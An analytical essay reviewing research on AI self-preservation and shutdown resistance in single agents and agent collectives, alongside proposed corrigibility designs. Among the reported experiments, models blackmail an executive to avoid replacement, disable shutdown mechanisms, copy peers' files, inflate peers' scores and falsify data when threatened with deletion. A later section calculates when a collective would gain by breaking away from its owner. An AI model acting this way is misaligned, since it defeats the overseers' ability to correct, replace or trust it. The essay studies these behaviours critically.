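A model that valued its own survival would have had the strongest reason to resist when it was about to be wiped, and finishing its task would not have made it more willing to be shut down. Gemini's compliance in both cases fits a model that values staying on only as a way to complete its task. However, Gemini might still resist on rare occasions. If it did so 0.3 percent of the time, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs.

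However, Palisade Research, which ran the original experiment, found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again (cited in Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). This could mean that the models valued survival, but they may also have resisted because a model that never runs again can't finish its math problems later.

The Google DeepMind researchers blame unclear instructions for the resistance. In 89 percent of the runs in which a forewarned Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that the warning might be part of the challenge. This explanation is largely compatible with the instrumental account, because a model that is unsure which instruction has priority, and carries on for the sake of its task, is still preserving itself as a means. Some critics replied that the model may well recognize that staying on would help, but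 give more weight to a clear order. Members of both research teams agree that a drive to finish the task explains the resistance better than a general wish to survive. Whether to expect the same from future models in other situations is still disputed.

Thorstad warns against inferring too much from this experiment. It used only one task, in which no model could have done serious harm, and once the instructions asked for compliance, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread shutdown resistance. The lack of serious harm matters less for a translation service, but the single task is a limitation. The service's work never ends, so it can't finish first and then comply, as a model with a short list of math problems can.

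### A replacement with the same goals

In 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. As Chin recounts, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

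One version came close to the test of a better successor. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal and described a replacement with the same priorities and better performance. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

Some models evidently didn't trust the description. They wrote that nobody could verify the replacement's priorities, or that an executive who was having an affair might be lying. A model that valued survival only as a means to its goal would also resist if it had these doubts. Other models hardly considered the replacement and reasoned that because they had been good for the company, shutting them down must be bad for it. A few wrote that self-preservation was critical, or made up an ethical rule that allowed it. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

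An unfinished task explains these results less well than it explains the math problems, and imitation is a better candidate. The emails contain a threat, a guilty secret and a deadline, as a thriller would, and the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. A model trained on human writing might continue the plot. Chin reports that Anthropic later cut Claude's rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 percent by training it on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. If stories can reduce the behavior, they may also have helped to produce it, although the principles could account for some of the change.

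Claude blackmailed much more often when it reasoned as if the situation were real than when it suspected a test, which is evidence against the idea that it was only playing along with a story. According to Chin, more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original blackmail test. But that test is now famous, and a model that misbehaves less when it suspects a test could also get a low score because it recognizes this one.

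### Arguing both sides of an upgrade

The role-swap test by Migliarini and colleagues casts a model as either a system in use or the candidate to replace it, and provides only benchmark scores for the two. Models defended whichever system they were playing in anywhere from 3.5 percent of scenarios (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 77.7 percent (a version of Grok 4 Fast without extended reasoning). They did this most often when the candidate was less than two percentage points better. When playing the current system, models cited the costs and risks of switching, but when playing the candidate with the same scores, they dismissed those costs and called the improvement a critical advantage.

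Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge the scenarios as outsiders, to check whether they were just favoring the side they had been given. The models' verdicts as candidates mostly agreed with their verdicts as outsiders. In the models with the highest rates, the verdicts given as the current system were the ones that diverged, which suggests that these models were resisting replacement rather than overselling themselves as candidates. However, the candidate had the better average score in every scenario, so a model that favored itself as candidate would often agree with an impartial judge anyway.

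More reasoning generally reduced the bias. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B reversed itself in 41.6 percent of scenarios when it reasoned first and in 85.6 percent when it didn't. This is easier to explain as a quick habit of defending an assigned role than as a conclusion that survival would serve the model's goals, because one would expect more reasoning to strengthen a tendency based on such a conclusion. But reasoning may also help a model detect the purpose of the test. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated lowered its reversal rate from 33.2 to 19.7 percent, while the rate for the version without reasoning hardly changed.

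The rate also depended on how the prompt described the successor. For Qwen3-30B without reasoning, it was 76.6 percent by default, 81.4 percent when the prompt mentioned a competitor, and 67.9 percent when it called the new model a fine-tuned version of the old one. With reasoning, the fine-tuned description lowered the rate from 33.2 to 16.7 percent, but the default rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so that drop may be partly noise. The lower rates don't favor either a motive to preserve goals or a motive to survive, because a fine-tuned version could reasonably be expected to share the old model's goals, and the old model might also count that version as itself.

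Migliarini and colleagues also gave models their real names and published benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89 percent of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, even though Claude had the stronger profile. Either replacement would have ended Gemini 2.5 Pro's service, so it seems to have been defending a product line rather than its own existence. The researchers cannot tell whether this preference comes from what the model knows about product families or from deliberate tuning.

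Even when told directly to accept replacement, Qwen3-30B without reasoning still had a self-preservation rate of 32.1 percent. Migliarini and colleagues take this as a sign that self-preservation is a robust objective that competes with instructions. With reasoning, the same instruction lowered the rate to 3.2 percent, so the model without reasoning may just have followed the instruction badly.

### Agents that need energy

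In the tests so far, the models only had to avoid a shutdown to stay alive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents something closer to a metabolism. The agents lived on a grid, where moving used two units of energy and standing still used one. They could collect more energy from sources on the grid, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

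In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent could kill its neighbor and take its energy, which would let the attacker stand still for at most 20 more steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, two Gemini models attacked in half, and the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away some of its energy in 83 percent of trials.

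These agents had no assigned task that the attacks could serve. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may have reflected genuine survival instincts, since it mostly disappeared once the danger was only part of a game. The added sentence may also have changed the kind of story the model was responding to. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. With so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would occur about 8 percent of the time even if the added sentence made no difference.

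Another experiment put survival in conflict with a task, which was to fetch a treasure to the north within 20 steps. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied, and GPT-4o-mini complied half the time. When the route crossed poison that would kill the agents soon after they stepped on it, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time.

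Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some agents put survival before their task. But even the agents that always entered the poison got only about half as far as they did on the safe route, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had no reason to enter. To separate the two motives, an experiment would need a poison slow enough for an agent to collect the treasure before dying. Only an agent that put survival first would then stay out.

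The simulation also produced behavior that neither motive explains. In another version, with plenty of energy and no instruction to reproduce, GPT-4o-mini agents still had offspring. Each one took 150 units of energy, enough for an agent to stand still for 150 steps, and the offspring did not help with any assigned task. Masumori and Ikegami think that models absorb ways of reasoning about survival from human writing, which would also explain reproduction. However, the prompt listed reproduction among the available actions. It also included a request for the agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings", which may have encouraged them to act like living things.

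### Protecting a peer

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and her colleagues tested whether AI models would protect other models (Kahn 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). An agent at a fictional company had to grade another agent's work or manage the server that held the other agent's files. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut the other agent down.

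All seven models in the first round of tests sometimes prevented the shutdown of another AI agent, although nobody had asked them to. Some inflated the other agent's scores, tampered with the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent's files to safety. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when it had reason to trust the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* also reports peer preservation in Claude Opus 4.5 and concludes that models can pursue goals that nobody assigned, even against the user's instructions.

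Persistence at a task cannot explain why the agents protected their peers, because the assigned task led to the peer's shutdown. The default prompt in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, tells agents to keep working until they have nothing left to do, but an agent that followed this instruction would have finished grading and let the peer be shut down. The agents also had no obvious reason to expect the peer's help later. They knew it only from a memory of earlier "trust games", which the researchers chose because they were unrelated to the current task. The agents protected trusted peers more, but sometimes also protected peers that had treated them badly.

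Other researchers repeated part of the experiment with five models. They confirmed that models protect trusted peers more, but their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Song's team also got different results when it reran that model in an unchanged setup, so the 99.7 percent figure may not describe the current model.

In the replication, the researchers also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. They found no significant difference between the two cases across four models. Song's team had suggested, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), that the behavior might come from a general aversion to harming other agents, or from "something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity now looks less likely, since it should have favored the AI peer. But with about 50 runs per condition, a single comparison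 could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

These experiments don't show a collective preserving itself. The two agents shared a history but did no joint work, and neither needed the other to keep working. In a real collective, protecting peers can even destroy the collective. The translation service survived its slump by stopping three of its twelve agents. If the other nine had prevented this out of loyalty, the service's remaining 120 credits would have run out in six days.

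Peer-preservation could still make a collective hard to take apart. If each of the eleven other agents independently had a 10 percent chance of blocking the shutdown of the twelfth, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69

Someone stopping the agents one by one would meet resistance most of the time at first, even if no agent cared about the service.

A peer can also affect how a model responds to its own shutdown. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials when a peer was present and in 1 percent when it was alone. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, reports even larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1 to 43 percent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A fixed wish to survive would not explain this, since shutdown ends the model's existence with or without a peer. In Song's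 experiment, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". If such reasoning drives the behavior, survival is again a means to a goal, in this case one the model picked up from its situation. But the mention of a partner might also just prompt the model to write about loyalty. In either case, tests of single agents may greatly underestimate how much the same agents would resist shutdown in a group.

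### How much does imitation explain?

Imitation can account for blackmail, reproduction and loyalty to a peer, which a plain drive to finish tasks doesn't explain well. But it can also account for almost any other behavior. People write about characters who cling to life and characters who give it up, so both resistance and compliance could count as imitation. Imitation also explains where a tendency came from without showing what the tendency is now. A model that picked up a wish to survive from novels might now pursue survival as a final goal, much as Allport's banker, a former sailor, still longed for the sea.

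A better question is whether self-preservation persists when irrelevant details change. In one set of tests, researchers gave agents realistic office tasks in which they could secretly act to protect themselves. Without added encouragement, nearly all models almost never did. But when the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a passage from the prompt of a commercial browser agent, it falsified data in 59 percent of runs of a scenario that threatened it with deletion. The rate fell to 3 percent when the model faced replacement without deletion, as expected if it cared about surviving. But the rate also fell to 7 percent when the researchers removed a single file-editing tool, and it was 63 percent when the model had no tools at all. If the model had a stable goal of survival, changing its tools should not affect its behavior in this way.

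More realistic settings also tend to produce less resistance. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini models on real coding work inside Google and found that they did not scheme unless something in the prompt encouraged it. Some did when the prompt urged them to be goal-directed or gave them a hidden goal. Kahn describes earlier work from Google DeepMind in which scheming for self-preservation nearly disappeared once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. This roughly fits the instrumental account, in which a stronger goal gives a model more reason to protect its ability to pursue that goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the goal's importance, so peer-preservation probably needs a different explanation.

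Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or early 2026, many of which developers have since replaced. Claude's scores on the blackmail test show how quickly training can change a particular behavior. The rates therefore don't reliably predict what the newest models would do, but they are still useful for comparing explanations.

### Resistance that serves no goal

If a model still resisted shutdown in better experiments that ruled out unclear instructions, an assigned task and imitation of a story as explanations, it would be reasonable to say that the model had survival as a final goal. But a wish to survive, whether programmed or learned, doesn't make a system precarious. The files that store a language model don't decay while it is idle, and the server keeps running whatever the model writes.

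The differences between models support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast are at opposite ends of the scale in the role-swap test, but other people's machines keep both programs running. Their different rates therefore can't come from a difference in how much each must do to stay in existence. Similarly, Anthropic's training changed what Claude did under threat without changing what kept it running.

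The energy simulation has the same problem. An agent's energy is a number in the simulation, and the language model behind the agent works just as well with one unit left as with 300. Like the video-game character with a health bar, the agent disappears only because the program removes it. The researchers imposed the need for energy, even if the agents followed the rule about it with great skill.

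Compliance with shutdown isn't evidence against the enactive account either. Nothing in these tests fails before the shutdown, so a simple self-maintaining system would have nothing to respond to. To find such a system, researchers would have to damage a working group of agents, for instance by letting some of them crash, and see whether the others repaired the group when nobody had asked them to and no work depended on the repair.

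## What would each account have designers do?

If a group of agents resists shutdown in order to finish a job, designers can try to change how its goal treats shutdown. A group that repaired itself even when no work depended on it would need a different remedy, because survival would be a norm of the group's organization and resistance might continue under a new goal. Researchers have worked out several ways to change the goal, but have paid much less attention to who maintains the group.

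### Asking before acting

One well-known design makes a system uncertain about its own goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. A rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth

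E[max(U, 0)]

This is at least max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the other two options. The robot has no incentive to stop the human from switching it off, because she does so only when the action would have been bad for her.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which a program can either book an expensive hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. The value of the booking is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If the program asks first, there is a 90 percent chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

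That is a small advantage. Alice might be lying or deceiving herself, or the program might mishear her. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the program does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. For a less confident program, with values between −40 and 60, asking remains worthwhile until about 31 percent of answers are misleading.

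Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference depends on the human's judgment. They wouldn't want a self-driving car to offer an off-switch to a toddler traveling alone. But Neth points out that the game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right goal, and that they now have to specify the right starting beliefs instead. He adds that an agent that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid learning what people prefer, because the evidence could mislead it. These are good objections to any guarantee of deference, although a system uncertain of its own usefulness would still defer in many cases.

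A translation service built this way would treat an order to close as evidence that people no longer needed its work. If it was very confident that people still needed it, it might dismiss the order as a mistake. It would also have information that its owner lacked, since its agents read every document. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when an AI system has private information, it sometimes avoids shutdown even if the human it assists is perfectly rational. Letting the human and the system communicate in a limited way can even make the system defer less.

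### Indifference to length of life

Thornley's earlier work showed that an agent able to compare any two futures will usually have a motive to interfere with its shutdown button. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore proposes training agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent might prefer translating more documents to fewer in a one-week life, and likewise in a one-year life, but it would have no preference between the week and the year, however many documents each contained.

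Under Thornley's behavioral definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. To train an agent to choose this way between lives of different lengths, he gives it less reward if it keeps choosing the same length and prevents it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before.

In one of his examples, an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips can either allow or resist a shutdown. If it resists, it loses one paperclip now but is much more likely to run for longer.

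| Choice | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life, and at both lengths it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown. He proves that, given a few further conditions, the agent will never resist if resisting leaves it worse off at some lengths and no better off at any.

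Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a man who doesn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would rather have kept the money. The man overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar charge in his paper by arguing that such reasoning goes wrong only for someone who would rather pay and avoid the bad outcome than keep the money and suffer it. His agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But its owner loses the work and may well prefer the longer life.

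Thorstad illustrates the drawback with a game in which agents collect coins and can press a button to extend play from two steps to five. Carissa Cullen and colleagues used Thornley's method to train agents in games like this one. The agents scored almost perfectly on a measure that compares the coins they collected with the most they could have collected in a game of the same length. But an agent that picks a length at random collects fewer coins on average than one that always extends the game. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields 100, the random agent averages 50.5.

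Thornley doesn't expect agents in real use to pick a length at random like this, because every length will remain possible whatever they do. The preferences would then have a different drawback. Suppose the translation service is losing money and could find a cheaper host by giving up a day's work, or 70 documents. Searching might keep it running for years longer, but for any given lifespan, it would translate 70 fewer documents. With Thornley's preferences it would therefore not search, and someone else would have to look after its finances.

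The method also has a gap when applied to collectives, though this is an inference because Thornley writes about single agents. Stopping one of the twelve translation agents may reduce the number of documents translated without shortening the service's life. Restarting the agent would then increase that number, however long the service lasted. A service with Thornley's preferences would therefore have a reason to restart an agent that its owner had deliberately stopped. Training each agent to be indifferent to the length of its own life wouldn't solve this, because one agent could still have a reason to prevent another's shutdown.

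### Shutdown as the only goal

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its owner makes shutdown hard to reach and offers it in exchange for work. The translation service, for example, might earn shutdown by translating 100,000 documents. The obstacles can also act as a tripwire. If the shutdown button is in a safe that only a hacker could open, a system that learns to hack will open it and switch itself off.

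Such a system might also misbehave so that somebody will turn it off. Goldstein and Robinson imagine one that produces disturbing pictures instead of the cute animal pictures it should be producing. They suggest punishing this with a slow shutdown, which would leave the system almost off, with too little computing power to cause more trouble. They also treat the loss of usefulness as a "safety tax". Developers could avoid this loss by using shutdown-seeking systems only to test their methods and then deploying systems with other goals, but the deployed systems would have no tripwire.

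Collectives make this design riskier. A shutdown-seeking system might create new agents to finish its work sooner, and these might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect the system to give these agents the same safe goal, because it would worry about them as human designers worry about AI. That seems too optimistic, since a system that wants only to be off has little reason to care what its agents do afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson also mention the danger that a system might consider itself identical with all its copies and try to destroy the world to ensure none survived. A service made up of twelve copies of one model might easily see itself this way.

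A more modest proposal is to remove only the wish to survive. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, calls for systems that value their continued operation only for what it adds to their goal. A service that expected to translate 100,000 more documents would still value staying open as much as it valued those translations. Survival would no longer be a final goal, but it would still be a means, so the instrumental account would predict as much resistance to shutdown as before. Mao adds a separate constraint that prevents a system from including its own existence in its reasoning about means, and most of any reduction in resistance would have to come from that constraint.

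### Taking maintenance away from the collective

None of these designs changes what keeps a collective running. Suppose the translation service meets the enactive conditions for agency and its owner trains it to welcome closure. It might welcome the closure notice and still restart every agent that the host stopped, because restarting agents is how the group keeps going. Training that changed only the stated goal might not work, but training that also changed the restarting behavior might, since a group of programs is organized largely by what its members are disposed to do.

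The enactive account suggests a different remedy, although this is an inference from its definitions. People would control the collective's computing resources, its repairs and the replacement of its members, so that it never had to maintain itself. The owner of the translation service would pay the host directly. An agent could report that another had crashed but could not restart it, and the owner would decide whether to replace the crashed agent. The service would then rely on its owner for maintenance, much as the kitten relies on its mother for warmth.

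This has a cost too. Suppose that each agent has a 10 percent chance of crashing on any given day and that the owner restarts the crashed ones only on Mondays. The average number of agents running over the week is

12 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁶) / 7 ≈ 8.9

The service would lose about a quarter of its capacity. The host could avoid most of this loss with a simple program that restarts agents immediately unless the owner has stopped them. On the enactive definition, the program would belong to the service's environment as long as it didn't depend on the agents. If the agents began writing its updates, it might become part of the collective.

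In the nearest published proposal, *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) calls for engineering standards that forbid autonomous systems to harvest energy directly from their environment, and for energy audits that could detect emerging agency. The translation service gets its electricity from its host, so it would comply with the ban, and regulators would also have to restrict its use of money. The ban might also rule out a self-steering rover with solar panels, even if the rover were harmless.

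If the instrumental account is correct, the service would still have a motive to preserve itself even if humans maintained it. A service that wanted to translate as many documents as possible could flatter its owner, conceal its mistakes or look for a host that let it restart its own agents. Taking away its control over repairs could still prevent resistance by making that resistance less likely to succeed. Resistance becomes worthwhile at a 10 percent chance of success, so below that the service would comply, but only until it found a way to improve its chances.

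Designers who don't know which account is correct could use both remedies. The two are fairly compatible, because a service with Thornley's preferences won't give up any work to keep existing, so it needs someone else to maintain it anyway.

### Should designers make AI vulnerable?

Christov-Moore and colleagues want to do almost the opposite and build AI systems that can suffer damage and must maintain themselves, partly because they expect such systems to care about others. An agent that has reason to keep its partners' options open may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect agents that have experienced irreversible losses to be wary of drastic gambles.

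The step from depending on others to caring about them is the hardest to establish. In one cited experiment, an agent whose representation included the states of a "pet" gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that the pet could move more, although nothing explicitly rewarded it for helping. Similarly, when two agents each had to meet their own needs to survive, one helped the other only if its drive included the other's needs. In both cases, something more than vulnerability linked the two agents. If designers have to supply that link, they might be able to do so without making the agent vulnerable.

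It is also unclear whom such an agent would care about. A translation agent that extends its sense of self to whoever reliably supports its future might include the other eleven agents but not the owner, who can close the service. This could lead to more peer-preservation.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think that an AI agent with a strong goal of self-preservation could be especially dangerous. Because people can switch it off, it may have reason to end its dependence on them. It might make a deal with them while it was weak, but Bengio and colleagues expect the deal to last only until the agent could win a conflict. Predators can't do without their prey, but AI systems might replace people, as an invasive species can replace a native one, because developers design them to do things that people do now. If this is right, care based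 on mutual dependence might end when the dependence did.

But wanting to survive doesn't always give a system reason to break away. Suppose a collective's owner has a 2 percent chance of closing it each year, and an attempt to break away has a 30 percent chance of destroying the collective but otherwise makes it safe for good. Its chance of lasting n years with its owner is 0.98ⁿ, which is above 70 percent for the first 17 years. A collective that planned ten years ahead should therefore stay, while one that planned a century ahead should leave, because it would have only about a 13 percent chance of lasting that long with its owner. The argument is strongest for capable systems that plan far ahead, which are the ones that worry Bengio and colleagues. A simple self-maintaining system wouldn't make deals or plan to break them.

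Hossaini thinks serious harm doesn't require planning. Smallpox and zebra mussels spread without it, and he considers machines with this biological kind of agency a more immediate threat than superintelligence. His examples include a robot from 1998 that used a simple neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He argues that such a machine could become invasive if it could make its own replacements, but he only supposes this ability, which the robot's learning doesn't demonstrate. He allows that machine agents of this kind may already exist on the internet, but offers no evidence. His worry applies to the vulnerable systems that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose only if those systems could also reproduce.

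### Could dismantling wrong a collective?

If designers built a collective with norms of its own, dismantling it would make it fail by those norms, but that alone doesn't seem to make dismantling it wrong. Handwashing also makes many bacteria fail by their own norms, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. Someone who believes every living thing has a moral claim might disagree, but would still have to explain why a self-maintaining group of programs should count as alive.

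Having a goal doesn't seem to be enough either. A chess program has the goal of winning, but nobody wrongs it by beating it. An owner who kept running the kind of system Goldstein and Robinson propose would frustrate its only goal, but running it wouldn't obviously be cruel.

These cases seem to lack a subject, someone for whom things can feel good or bad. Christov-Moore and colleagues draw on theories that connect feeling with self-maintenance. On these theories, feelings are based on predicted changes in an agent's ability to stay intact, and stress arises when the agent can't immediately resolve a predicted decline. The translation service might predict that its money will run out in ten days, and a day later, in nine. But a spreadsheet could make the same predictions without feeling anything. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that stress can make an organism more ready to revise its model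 of the world and its behavior. A service could be built to do the same, and it would still be unclear whether anything felt bad to it.

The service might not have feelings even if its agents did, given Stapleton and Froese's doubts about collective subjects. In that case, stopping the agents might wrong them, but cutting the links between them would wrong them only if they suffered from the separation or had some other claim to stay together. If the service were itself a subject, cutting the links could end that subject even while all twelve agents kept running. Pausing the service and reliably restoring it would probably be less serious, unless the restored service were a different subject.

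Harming a subject also doesn't always wrong it. An owner might be justified in dismantling a collective that could suffer if this was the only way to prevent serious harm to people. It would be harder to justify closing it just to save the 90 credits a day it costs to run.
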